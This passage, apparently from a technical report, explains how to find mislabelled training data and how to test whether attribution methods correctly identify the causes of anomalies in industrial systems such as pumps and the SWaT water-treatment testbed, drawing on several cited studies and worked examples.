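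The dataset most like the pump's is Sensorless Drive, a set of current measurements from electric motors with intact and defective parts. On this dataset, the recommended method missed 0.6% of the errors, while confident learning with out-of-sample predictions missed 18 to 20%. A utility is unlikely to get such good results from its own records, because the researchers created these errors by changing a random 20% of the labels, so nothing in the measurements supported the wrong answer. A technician is more likely to mislabel an ambiguous window, where the measurements give the software less evidence of the mistake.

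The benchmark did not include time series. The shares of errors given above would remain even if a specialist correctly relabelled every error on the list.

### Rare cases with correct labels

Detection software flags a label when the model's prediction contradicts it, which can also happen when an unusual fault is labelled correctly. Suppose the pump data include only one jammed impeller. When the model predicts the windows from that jam, its training data contain no jams, so it gives them a low fault probability and their correct labels rank as the most suspect. If the developer deletes suspect windows automatically, the next model will have no example of a jam to learn from. An engineer who reads "jammed impeller, from 14:20" in the root-cause label will keep those windows.

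*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) covers a related problem with rare classes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the windows to which it gives a 70% chance of a fault should contain one. Many models give probabilities that are too low for a rare class and too high for a common one, which makes every label in the rare class look doubtful.

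The researchers illustrate this with text messages that keyword rules had labelled as spam or legitimate. About 90% of the messages were legitimate. Without calibration, the five most suspicious labels were all "spam", and three of the five were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had labelled legitimate. For a utility, the equivalent would be finding faults that somebody had recorded as normal operation.

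Calibration makes a small correction to a trained model's probabilities so that they better fit the labels in a separate set of examples. Chibane and colleagues tested this with four detection methods on 19 datasets of text and tabular data. Uncalibrated detectors removed examples of rare classes disproportionately often, while calibrated detectors removed them at about the same rate as other examples. For all four methods, models trained on the remaining data did significantly better when the detector was calibrated. Calibrating on a set that contained wrong labels helped less, but was not significantly worse than not calibrating.

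Dozens of calibration examples brought some benefit, and the gains levelled off in the hundreds. The pump utility would probably need more, because a random hundred of its windows contain about two faults. Calibration may also do little for the jammed impeller. The study used rare classes as a stand-in for difficult examples, whereas the jam is a rare kind of fault within an already rare class. Correcting the average probability for "fault" doesn't help the model recognise jams.

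### Mistakes the model has learned

If a mistake is frequent and consistent, the model learns it as a rule, and its predictions match the wrong labels. One class in the clothing dataset had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Pickler and colleagues observed that most detection methods did no better than chance in that class.

The same can happen with bearing failures if the utility applies the label "fault" only to the last hour before each repair. Splitting the data into five groups doesn't help, because all five contain the same mistake.

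When faults are rare, randomly checking the unflagged windows takes a lot of work for each fault found. If 20 faults are hidden among the 9,771 windows labelled "normal", a random sample of 500 will contain about one. If the engineer finds none, the share of hidden faults could still be as high as about 0.6%, or nearly 60 windows. The engineer will usually find more by checking windows that other evidence points to, such as those from the days before each repair ticket or from hours when the operator logged noise.

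### Missing labels in images

The most common mistake in inspection images may be a missing label. Reviewers have to search the whole image to find one, whereas they can find a wrong label by checking the areas already marked.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured this in KITTI, a public set of street images for self-driving car research. They first built a more reliable set of pedestrian labels for 1,497 images. Several annotators drew boxes around every person they could find. Eleven people then judged whether each box showed a real human and what that human was doing, and the researchers collected more answers where people disagreed. Checking each box took about two minutes of combined working time.

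By the strictest count, at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. The share rose to 49% when the researchers included small, distant and doubtful cases. They found 384 errors in their default setting, including 228 pedestrians with no label.

The researchers then tested whether software could find the errors with less human work. Object-detection models marked everything they classified as a pedestrian, and people checked only the marks that conflicted with the original labels. This found hundreds of errors in less time than people needed just to draw boxes by hand. However, of the 330 errors in the main comparison, one model could find at most 260 and the other at most 186, so up to 44% were missed. With looser rules about which people in the images to count, up to 66% were missed. The software can only suggest people the detection model has found, so errors involving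 hard-to-see people stay in the data.

The same limit would apply to a utility that uses its crack detector to look for missing crack labels. If the detector cannot recognise hairline cracks, it will not suggest any, and the corrected test set will still lack labels for the cracks the detector is worst at finding. A different model, or an inspector who searches a sample of images from scratch, has a better chance of finding them.

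Penquitt and colleagues also concluded that low-quality rechecking added more errors than it removed. The cheapest procedure, which asked people only whether a box showed a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. That question combines two judgements, since a cyclist or somebody sitting on a bench is human but does not count as a pedestrian in this dataset. An engineer rechecking pump windows may likewise do better with "Was the pump under normal load?" and "Is the vibration too high for that load?" than with "Is this a fault?"

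### Mislabelled attacks in web traffic

Another way to find wrong labels is to examine a model's failures and what it based those answers on. In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin (2026) did this with a public dataset of about 907,000 requests to an internet-facing website that ran on WordPress, a common publishing system. The data did not come from an infrastructure deployment or an OT network. A security filter had supplied the first labels, and the dataset's creators had reviewed and corrected them.

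The researchers trained two language models, programs that predict text, only on requests labelled "normal". Each model calculates how probable each fragment of a new request is in its context. The anomaly score is the average of −log(probability) over all fragments, so improbable text raises it. A request counts as an attack if its score exceeds a set threshold. The software also colours each fragment by its improbability, so an analyst can see which part of the request raised the score.

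The two models missed 24% and 15% of the attacks, and adjusting the training settings made little difference. The researchers then looked at the coloured versions of the missed attacks. In one, an intruder had tried to make the server display its password file, yet both models had treated the command as ordinary text. This suggested that similar commands were common in the "normal" training data, and a search confirmed it. The researchers collected attack patterns from other missed requests, searched for those too, and concluded that about 13.8% of the dataset was mislabelled.

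Confident learning might well have missed these errors, because the models had learned to treat the attacks as normal. The researchers could find them because other requests with the same patterns were correctly labelled "attack" and showed up as failures in the test. If every such request had been labelled "normal", the test would not have revealed a problem. It is also unclear how much the colouring helped, because the study had no comparison group of analysts who read the missed requests without it. A security analyst might have recognised a password-file command in plain text.

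The researchers automatically changed a label from "normal" to "attack" whenever a request contained one of the patterns, and they checked only some of the changes by hand. They acknowledge that some harmless requests may now be labelled "attack".

After retraining on the corrected data, the models missed 3.0% and 2.1% of attacks. False alarms rose from 1.7% to 2.3% of normal requests for one model and fell from 5.1% to 1.1% for the other. The researchers also corrected the test data, so these figures come from a different test than the earlier ones. If 13.8% of all requests changed label, the new test contains about 125,000 additional attacks, all with patterns that the researchers had already identified.

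These easy additions can't explain most of the improvement. The new test still includes all of the roughly 382,000 original attacks. The model missed 3.0% of about 507,000 attacks, or around 15,000. Even if all of those were original attacks, it would have missed about 4% of the originals, compared with 24% before. Cleaner training data therefore produced a much better detector on this dataset.

The gain may be smaller for new kinds of attack. The researchers chose which training examples to relabel by studying failures in the test set, so the correction was tailored to the attacks in that test. A third set of requests that nobody had looked at while making the corrections would give a fairer estimate.

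### Do cleaner labels make better models?

To answer this, a developer has to separate the effect on training from the effect on measurement. The pump utility could measure the first by training one model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then scoring both on the same carefully checked test set. It could measure the second by scoring the old model on both the original and the corrected test labels. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin compare the old model on old labels with the new model on new labels, which mixes the two effects.

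The calibration study comes closer to isolating the effect on training, because Chibane and colleagues kept the test labels clean. Selecting suspect examples more accurately led to better models. However, they removed these examples instead of correcting them, and used a clean validation set to decide how many to remove. A utility with few faults has more to lose by removing examples, and it may not have a clean set for making that decision.

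Some models may need less label cleaning. Zhong and colleagues trained a deliberately simple model on labelled anomalies and imitated careless labelling by adding errors to the labels, both at single time steps and over longer stretches. They claim that the model remains stable under moderate random errors because a model trained with labels needs to learn only the boundary between normal and anomalous readings, which scattered mistakes do not move very far. The argument is weaker for mistakes that are all in the same direction, such as leaving the early hours of every bearing failure labelled "normal", because those do move the boundary.

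The mislabelled web requests were errors of this second kind. They contained recurring attack patterns, and the models trained on them learned to let those patterns through. This may explain why correcting the labels helped so much there, even though models can tolerate random errors. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much cleaning will help. A utility needs to know whether its wrong labels have something in common, such as the same technician, pump or type of fault.

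Even a model designed for imperfect data may need that data cleaned. Factory inspection models often train only on pictures labelled as showing good parts, so a wrong label puts a picture of a defective part in the training set. Baitieva and colleagues tested how models cope with such mistakes, including InReaCh, which is designed to learn from unlabelled pictures by rejecting the anomalous ones during training. InReaCh did so poorly in this experiment that they left it out of the others.

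Engineers might also do better to label more events than to correct old labels. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained their model on the first part of a recording and tested it on the rest. With 12 labelled events, the model averaged 39.9 across six measures (higher is better), compared with 44.2 for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that uses no labels. With 23 events, the model averaged 46.7, compared with 44.5 for principal component analysis. The test portion changed between the two runs, but the score for principal component analysis hardly moved, so the additional training data probably account for most of the model's gain. If the pump utility's 200 faulty windows come from only a dozen breakdowns, a few more well-documented breakdowns may improve the model more than perfect labels on the existing ones.

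Adding data doesn't make up for wrong labels in a test set the way it can in a training set. If technicians keep mislabelling the same share of windows, a perfect detector will still appear to have 78.6% recall however many windows the utility adds. A utility with limited engineering time should therefore check its test labels first, starting with every window labelled "fault" and the days before known repairs. Without a reliable test, it can't tell whether its model has learned the errors in the training data.

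## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

With reliable test labels, the water utility can measure how often its pump model is right. The reasons shown beside each alarm need a separate check, because they usually come from separate software, which can misidentify why the model raised an alarm even when the alarm is correct. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 tried to measure the accuracy of attributions, the scores that rank inputs by their influence on the output. All four used recordings from the same water-treatment test plant in Singapore, but their results differ widely.

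### Changing the inputs

Suppose a pump model takes only pressure and vibration as inputs, and gives one window a fault score of 0.9. To measure how much each sensor contributed, the developer replaces a reading with a typical value from normal operation and runs the model again. For most models, this is the closest the developer can get to removing an input.

| Readings kept from the window | Model output |
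|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Pressure only | 0.3 |
| Vibration only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing pressure from the full window lowers the output by 0.4, and removing vibration lowers it by 0.6. These effects total 1.0, but the two readings together raised the output by only 0.8. Adding each reading separately to the typical values raises the output by 0.2 for pressure and 0.4 for vibration, a total of 0.6. Neither total equals 0.8 because the two readings reinforce each other, so removing them one at a time counts their joint effect twice, and adding them one at a time leaves it out.

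The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

share of input *i* = sum, over every group *S* of the other inputs, of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number in the group, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only that group keeps its real readings. With two inputs, every weight is one half:

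- pressure: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3
- vibration: ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5

The shares add up to 0.8, the full rise in the output.

Each extra sensor doubles the number of groups. The Singapore plant has 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves that act on the process), so there are over two quadrillion groups. SHAP, a widely used program, therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. LIME also changes the inputs many times, but it fits a straight-line model to the results and uses the slopes as scores. LEMNA, designed for security software, fits a mixture of such models, so it can follow sharper bends in the output.

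### Following the slope

Someone with access to the model's internals can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. One version of the saliency map multiplies each reading by its gradient. This takes little computation but can mislead when the output has levelled off. If vibration is so high that a little more barely changes the output, its gradient is close to zero, and the map assigns almost no importance to the reading that caused the alarm.

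Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over small steps from the typical readings to the actual ones. Let *p* and *v* stand for pressure and vibration, with 0 for the typical reading and 1 for the actual one. The formula 0.1 + 0.2*p* + 0.4*v* + 0.2*pv* reproduces the four outputs in the table. Its gradients at the actual readings are 0.4 for pressure and 0.6 for vibration, which equal the effects of removing one sensor at a time. Their averages along the path are 0.3 and 0.5, which equal the Shapley shares. On a real model, integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree.

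Shapley values and integrated gradients depend on what the developer treats as typical. A pump's vibration reading may look extreme compared with the yearly average but ordinary compared with other hours at full load.

### Two questions that need different tests

An attribution can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes the model, or it can point to a component that did not fail. The developer can check faithfulness with only the model, but needs root-cause labels to check whether the component failed.

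A common test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and check whether the output falls further than when the same number are removed at random. The test can understate an input's importance when two sensors measure the same vibration, because the model may rely on both and removing either one then changes little. Removing an input also means replacing its value, which can create windows that no pump could produce, such as full motor current with no flow. A model's output for an impossible window is poor evidence of how it handles real ones. Attribution methods that work by replacing inputs also have an advantage in this test, because it does the same.

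The developer can also overwrite what the model learned in training with random numbers and compute the attributions again. If the ranking hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned, and may just follow the size of the readings. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the ranking is accurate, because a ranking can change with the model and still describe it badly.

Stability is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of accuracy. In *From Graphs to Gradients*, Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) add small random noise to the inputs and measure stability as 1 minus the average change in the scores. They recommend this kind of robustness as a criterion when nobody knows the true cause. However, software that gave every sensor the same score for every alarm would get a perfect 1.

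To test whether attributions find the failed component, an engineer takes faults with a known cause and checks where the attributions rank that component. Staged attacks work well for this because their true cause is recorded.

### Attributions for attacks on water plants

The most thorough test of this kind is in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), where ICS stands for industrial control systems. Fung and colleagues used 47 real attacks from the two water testbeds, SWaT and WADI, in which the plants' operators falsified 67 sensor or actuator values in total. They also simulated a chemical plant and released 286 synthetic anomalies from it. Their main scores cover 156 manipulations: the 67 from the water testbeds and 89 of the synthetic ones. A separate experiment uses some of the stealthier synthetic anomalies.

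Five detectors were trained on data from normal operation. Three are neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that use the last 50 time steps from the whole plant to predict the next value of every sensor and actuator. An alarm goes off when the average squared error of these predictions exceeds a threshold. The other two, PASAD and an autoregressive model, are statistical methods that treat each sensor separately.

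The simplest way to explain such an alarm is to rank the components by their own prediction errors. Kravchik and Shabtai had earlier reported that this located eight of ten SWaT attacks within the few highest-ranked components, but the dataset contains 32 attacks. Fung and colleagues applied the method to every manipulation that each detector caught:

| Detector | Manipulations caught | True component ranked first | True component in top ten | Average position |
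|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

The average position is the true component's place in the ranking divided by the number of components. Lower is better, and guessing would give about 0.5. At SWaT, 0.187 means roughly tenth place out of 51, so an engineer working down the list would typically check nine healthy components first.

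Fung and colleagues then tried eight attribution methods on the neural networks: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, a method that replaces one input at a time, and four based on gradients. They first ran a controlled test that approximates a test of faithfulness. They took a normal window and treated the model's own prediction as the correct answer, so the error was zero. They then shifted one input by two standard deviations. That input was the only possible source of error, so a faithful attribution should rank it first.

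The saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, they gave the altered input average ranks of 2.6, 2.6 and 3.8, compared with 16.4 for raw prediction error. Raw error does badly because it shows which predictions went wrong, and these may not be the predictions for the altered input. A false pressure reading, for example, can spoil the prediction for flow. The more elaborate gradient methods, including integrated gradients, did not beat the plain saliency map. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because no single set of typical readings represents a plant's normal behaviour well.

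The order reversed on the attacks. When the researchers computed attributions at the moment of the alarm, the three best methods had average positions between 0.193 and 0.257, worse than raw error for every neural network. The methods' success with one altered input in an otherwise normal window did not carry over to a plant where pumps and valves respond to the attack.

### The moment of the alarm

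Much of the difficulty comes from timing. For 52 of the 103 manipulations that the CNN detected, the alarm came within 50 time steps of the start, so the model's input still included normal readings. LEMNA's average position was 0.388 for these early alarms and 0.096 for alarms that came after at least 100 steps.

A later alarm does not make every explanation method more accurate. For the CNN, the saliency map's average position worsened from 0.145 when the alarm came 50 to 99 steps after the attack started to 0.225 when it came later. By then, other components have reacted to the false value and look abnormal too. In one SWaT attack, the testers raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which shut down part of the treatment process. The GRU triggered an alarm more than 100 seconds later, when errors had spread to other sensors.

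Fung and colleagues repeated the comparison with a window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA's average position improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM, and it now beat raw error on all three. LEMNA did about as well on attacks the detector had missed, with an average position of 0.106 for the CNN, whereas raw error worsened to 0.334.

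An operator doesn't know when an attack began, so these better figures don't apply to live use. They are more relevant to a later investigation, when an engineer can try several starting points in the stored data. Fung and colleagues recommend using attributions this way.

### Switches, slow changes and combined scores

Attributions were least accurate for actuators with a few fixed states, such as a valve that is either open or closed. With the window at the start of the attack, LEMNA's average position for the CNN was 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for continuously adjustable actuators, but 0.291 for fixed-state actuators. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat a switch as if it could take any value between its states. The type of plant may explain part of the gap, since SWaT's valves and pumps are switches, while the simulated chemical plant supplied 33 of the 60 actuator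 manipulations.

Small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones, and attacks on several components at once were harder to attribute than attacks on one. With the CNN, LEMNA's average position was 0.252 for attacks on several components and 0.070 for attacks on one.

Gradual changes produced even worse results. In five cases from the simulated plant, the researchers compared a sudden false value with one that rose gradually to the same level. With the gradual change, the CNN's average time to an alarm rose from 200 to 1,232 seconds, and LEMNA's average position went from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than guessing. Five cases are a small sample, but the result should concern a utility that wants explanations for maintenance, because a bearing that is wearing out changes more like the gradual rise than the sudden jump.

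Because the methods failed on different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined them. After putting the scores on a common scale, they added them up as follows:

- for a sensor: raw error + saliency map + LEMNA
- for an actuator: raw error + 2.5 × saliency map + 2.5 × LEMNA

For the CNN, this combination beat each method alone at most of the time steps the researchers checked, whether they counted from the start of the attack or from the alarm. When the start time was unknown, it worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose the weight of 2.5 after trying a range of values on these same attacks, so another plant may need a different weight.

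### Comparing with similar normal hours

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of impossible windows. Suppose a pump is running slowly at night, with low flow and low motor current. Replacing the motor current reading with an average daytime value creates a mismatch with the low flow. The detector reacts to this mismatch, so the score for motor current partly reflects a problem that the test created.

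Their method instead looks for normal windows in which all the other sensors behaved much as they do now, and borrows the replacement from those:

score of a sensor = average of [anomaly score of the window − anomaly score with that sensor's readings borrowed from a similar normal window]

The method averages over three similar windows. Searching for similarity among thousands of raw readings is unreliable, so the method first compresses each window into a few numbers. One version does this with a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE), and another uses a mapping technique called UMAP. Both still rely on the other sensors to reflect the plant's state reasonably accurately, which they may not do late in an attack, when many of them have reacted.

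On SWaT, the VAE version placed an average of 53.7% of an attack's true components in its top three. ShaTS, a Shapley method for time series, was the strongest competitor at 39.3%. Both methods explained the same detector, which makes the comparison useful. The VAE version's lead amounts to about five of the 36 attacks.

The average does not show how much the results varied between attacks. The VAE version found every true component in 17 attacks, only some of them in 5, and none in the other 14. Even a correctly identified component could receive little of the total attribution. The true sensor received about 95% in one success but only about 10% in another.

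The UMAP version also found no true components in 14 attacks. Both versions failed on ten of the same attacks, and each failed on four where the other found at least one true component. The two versions differ only in how they search for similar windows, so a choice that an operator would never see can change which component is listed first.

The top-three figure also varied with the detector, ranging from 42.5% to 56.4% across five detectors with the VAE version of the method. The detector with the lowest figure was slightly better at catching attacks than the one used for the 53.7% result, so a utility can't assume that good detection means good attributions.

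The ordinary version of SHAP placed only 5.5% of true components in the top three, while picking three of 51 at random would give about 5.9%. Fung and colleagues got results from SHAP that were clearly better than chance, though they used a different scoring method and different detectors. The low score here may reflect how SHAP was set up, and beating a baseline that performs no better than guessing is little evidence for a new method.

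Mishra and colleagues also tried their method on a working blast furnace with over 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that it identified the correct group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated, but the paper gives no count, and the data are confidential. The engineers judged finished attribution charts, so they may have agreed partly because the charts looked plausible.

### Models of the plant itself

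A digital twin is a computer model that imitates a physical plant. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a graph of which components influence which others, such as a tank level that starts a pump. When the plant behaves abnormally, the software estimates how far the overall anomaly score would fall if one component returned to normal and the components it influences changed in response. In principle, this distinguishes a false level reading from the pump response it caused.

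Homaei and colleagues claim that their method ranked the true cause first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for integrated gradients, the best of three standard methods. They do not state when they computed the attributions or which model the standard methods explained. If the standard methods explained a weaker detector, the gap reflects differences in both the detectors and the attribution methods.

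Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It gives 78.4% both for three datasets together and for SWaT alone. The accuracies for five types of SWaT attack, weighted by the number of attacks, average about 83%, although counting undetected attacks as failures would bring this close to 78%. Homaei and colleagues say in one place that the code is available and in another that it is not public. Independent researchers need to replicate the result before a utility relies on it.

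Evangelatos and colleagues model the plant with an "energy" function, which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for unusual ones. A component's score is the rate at which the energy changes with its reading. For a component with only two states, such as a valve that is either open or closed, the software compares the energy of those two states. This avoids treating the valve as half open, which addresses a weakness that Fung and colleagues found.

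They report that the component ranked first was always correct on SWaT once the model included enough of the plant's variables. GNNExplainer, the only method they compared it with, stayed close to zero on the same measure, but it explains the predictions of graph neural networks, so it was explaining a different model. Another measure, which covers the whole ranking, got worse for both methods as they added variables, and it is hard to see why that would happen while the top-ranked choice became always correct.

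### Whether the later results show progress

The figures from the four studies can't go into one league table, even though all of them use SWaT.

| Study | SWaT attacks | Measure | Time of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | 32, with 43 manipulations | Average position of each true component | At the alarm, and from the labelled start |
| Mishra and colleagues | 36 | Share of true components in the top three | Not stated |
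| Homaei and colleagues | 41 | Whether the top-ranked component is the main cause | Not stated |
| Evangelatos and colleagues | Labelled attack scenarios | Share of the top-ranked components that are true causes | During attack periods |

The choice of measure alone can change whether an explanation is judged accurate. Suppose an attack falsifies two of the 51 components, and a method ranks them 1st and 20th. If the component ranked 1st is the main cause, Homaei and colleagues would count this as a success. The measure used by Mishra and colleagues would give 50%. The average position, as a fraction of the 51, would be 0.21, slightly worse than the CNN's raw errors achieved across all three plants.

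Timing may matter even more, because LEMNA's average position more than halved when Fung and colleagues moved the window. A later method could therefore look twice as good just because it takes its ranking from a well-chosen moment.

None of the three later studies compares its method with LEMNA or the combined score, the best performers in 2024. Mishra and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that borrowing readings from similar normal windows beats some other methods on the same detector, but nobody has shown that it beats the combined score. To find out, researchers would need to run both methods on one detector, with the same attacks and labels, and compute the rankings when the alarm goes off. Fung and colleagues have published their code, so this would not be a large project.

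### When the label or the model is wrong

All these scores rely on the root-cause label being correct. Suppose the pump model flags a jammed impeller and the attribution correctly points to it. The technician clears the jam and replaces a worn bearing, but records only the bearing on the ticket. A reviewer who relies on the ticket will mark the explanation wrong.

A few such tickets can change the result considerably. Suppose the attribution names the true component for 30 of 40 alarms, an accuracy of 75%. Technicians recorded the wrong component for 8 of the 40, including 6 of the 30 for which the attribution was correct. If none of the wrong labels matches a wrong attribution, the measured accuracy is 24 out of 40, or 60%. As with detectors, matching mistakes can also raise the score, for example if a method tends to name bearings and technicians write "bearing" whenever they are unsure.

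Two papers that use the SWaT dataset may label the same attack differently. Homaei and colleagues describe attack 1 as tampering with a water-level sensor, LIT101, and count it as a success that their method ranked this sensor above a valve, MV101. Mishra and colleagues list the valve as a true component in attack 1. The papers may number the attacks differently, but if they mean the same attack, the same ranking could be right under one label and wrong under the other.

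The label's start time can also be wrong. Fung and colleagues got LEMNA's best results from windows that began at the attack start time the testers had recorded. A utility that takes start times from repair tickets may place the window hours too late, after the effects have spread through half the pumping station, and then blame the attribution method for the poor results.

Even if the labels are correct, the model may be at fault. Suppose crews usually open a bypass valve before they log a pump fault, and the model has learned to raise an alarm when that valve opens. A faithful attribution will identify the valve as the reason for the alarm, even though the actual fault is a failed bearing. Evangelatos and colleagues note that if a network has learned misleading correlations, GNNExplainer's explanations will faithfully reproduce them.

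Raw prediction errors show how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Their average triggers the alarm, so they describe exactly how it arose. But the manipulated component had the largest error in at most 39% of the cases that any detector caught. The autoregressive model and PASAD did worst, probably because they process each sensor separately and can't distinguish a false reading from another component's normal response to it.

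When an attribution and a root-cause label disagree, the engineer can begin with the removal test. If replacing the top-ranked input barely changes the output and no duplicate sensor explains this, the attribution is probably unfaithful. If the output falls sharply, the model relies on that input, and the engineer should check the label against the repair evidence. The engineer has good reason to suspect that the model has learned the wrong thing only if the evidence supports the label.

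## Expert review of explanations

An engineer needs a root-cause label to test an attribution against the component that failed, and most of the pump utility's windows have none. The engineer can still look at the readings that led to a flag and judge whether a fault would disturb them. Expert review means doing this for many cases, mainly to find spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no dependable link to the condition of interest. A model that relies on a spurious cue can pass every test on data from the same source, because the cue is present there too.

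### Two models that were right for the wrong reason

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a model deliberately trained to rely on an irrelevant cue. The model sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children before puberty, and the model learned to choose that group whenever it saw the tag. It would usually be right on new images tagged the same way, even though the tag has nothing to do with the bones. An infrastructure model could make the same mistake if inspectors had sprayed paint beside each crack before photographing it.

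*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) gives an example using a microphone as the sensor. The researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a model trained to recognise emotions would learn to rely on them. They then used software to score each moment of a recording by its importance to the model. The scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a moment inside a cough scored higher than one outside it about 92% of the time.

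The researchers also trained a model on the original recordings. For one happy speaker, the software gave the most importance to the word "great", which is sensible, but it also gave some to the added cough. The researchers think this was because the training data contained very few coughs. A reviewer who sees a cough highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model has learned a rule about coughs. The researchers claim that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but the AUC measures only what the software highlighted, not whether anyone would notice.

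### Recording the evidence first

An engineer who sees the explanation first will tend to find reasons for it, the same anchoring problem that suggested labels cause. Engineers should therefore examine the sensor traces before they see the model's answer or its attribution.

The developer first picks the cases. For the pump model, a set of 100 windows might contain 30 correct flags, 30 false alarms, 20 missed faults and 20 windows with scores just above or below the alarm threshold. The faulty windows should come from as many separate breakdowns as possible. At ten minutes per window, the set takes one engineer about 17 hours to review.

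For each window, the engineer writes down:

- whether there is a fault, and how sure they are
- which readings show it, in which direction they moved and from what time
- what further evidence would change their mind.

One entry might read "jammed impeller, fairly sure; motor current up and flow down from 14:20; normal flow on the second meter would rule it out".

The technician who labelled the window may already have noted the reasons for the label. Reviewers can compare the model's explanation with those notes, which the model can't have influenced because the technician wrote them before it existed. The notes need to refer to the sensors, though, because a reviewer can't tell from "saw the jam" which readings the model should have used. The labelling form should therefore have a field for the readings as well as the cause.

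Adebayo and colleagues used expert evidence in a similar way. A radiologist marked and ranked the parts of the hand that a doctor examines to judge age, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The researchers then measured how closely the ranking from a model without a planted cue matched the radiologist's.

The engineer sees the model's answer and attribution only after recording the evidence. Suppose the model has eight inputs, the engineer named three, and two of them are among the attribution's top three. Two random choices of three inputs from eight would share 3 × 3 / 8, or about 1.1, on average. With so few inputs, a high overlap in one case is weak evidence that the attribution matches the engineer's reasoning, so the engineer should also compare the direction and timing of the change.

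When a flag is correct but the explanation points to the wrong evidence, the model may be right for the wrong reason, which a test score can't reveal. False alarms often make it easier to see which cue the model relied on, because there is no real fault to account for the flag. Missed faults show which evidence the engineer used and the model did not. In borderline windows, a weak cue can decide the model's output, but engineers are also most likely to disagree about these cases, so two of them should review each one independently.

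### Finding a pattern and testing it

One odd attribution may be an accident, so the developer counts how often each input appears among the top three and how often the engineer named it. Suppose the counts for motor temperature are as follows.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Motor temperature in the attribution's top three | Motor temperature named by the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 30 | 21 | 2 |
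| False alarms | 30 | 26 | 1 |
| Missed faults | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Borderline | 20 | 9 | 1 |

The attribution ranks motor temperature highly for 47 of the 60 flags, while the engineer named it for three. The engineer checks the dates and sees that most of the false alarms and most of the breakdowns in the training data came in summer. Motors run warmer in summer, so the model may be treating warm weather as a sign of a fault.

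Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, describe a possible real example of this kind of cue. At Idaho National Laboratory, they built models that use sensor data to detect fouling in a nuclear power plant's cooling-water system. One input was a motor temperature that rises in summer and falls in winter. If fouling is also more common at some times of year, a model could use that temperature to infer the time of year.

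A suspicion of this sort has to be tested on the model. Adebayo and colleagues define a measure for it, the spurious score. They take inputs that don't contain the cue and that the model does not assign to the suspect class, add the cue, and run the model again:

spurious score = number that the model now assigns to the suspect class / number of inputs changed

The study called a model flawed if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every planted cue and class. A model from a real plant may well score between these thresholds.

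For the pump, the developer could take 500 winter windows that the model left unflagged and replace their motor temperatures with readings from healthy summer windows at a similar load. The summer windows need to be healthy because a failing bearing also heats a motor. If the model now flags 210 of the 500, the score is 0.42. As a control, the developer swaps in temperatures from other healthy winter windows. If the model then flags only 15, or 3%, the swap itself does not explain the 210 flags, and the model responds to the season.

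The reverse test estimates how much this matters. Suppose 140 of the 160 faults that the model catches happened in summer. The developer replaces the temperatures in those windows with winter ones, and the model then flags only 80 of the 140. With the 20 caught in other seasons, that makes 100 of the 200 faults, so recall could fall from 80% to about 50% if the same faults happened in winter. This estimate is rough because a fault may change the other readings differently in cold weather.

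For images, the developer would paste the paint mark onto pictures of sound concrete and edit it out of pictures of cracked concrete. The edits also need a control, such as a patch of the same size in another colour, because the model may react to any sign of editing.

The test shows that the model relies on the feature, but not that the feature is spurious. Raising the vibration reading would also produce flags, as it should. Adebayo and colleagues write that only someone who knows the field can decide whether a signal is spurious, so the engineer still has to explain why the season shouldn't count as evidence of a fault. The developer can then consider how to correct the model, possibly by retraining it.

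The test also doesn't require an explanation. An engineer who knows how the utility collected its data can list likely cues in advance, such as the season, the station, a replaced sensor or the crew that took the photographs, and the developer can test each one. Explanations are useful for suggesting cues that nobody thought to list. Experiments with people can test whether they do this well.

### Why agreement with an expert is not proof

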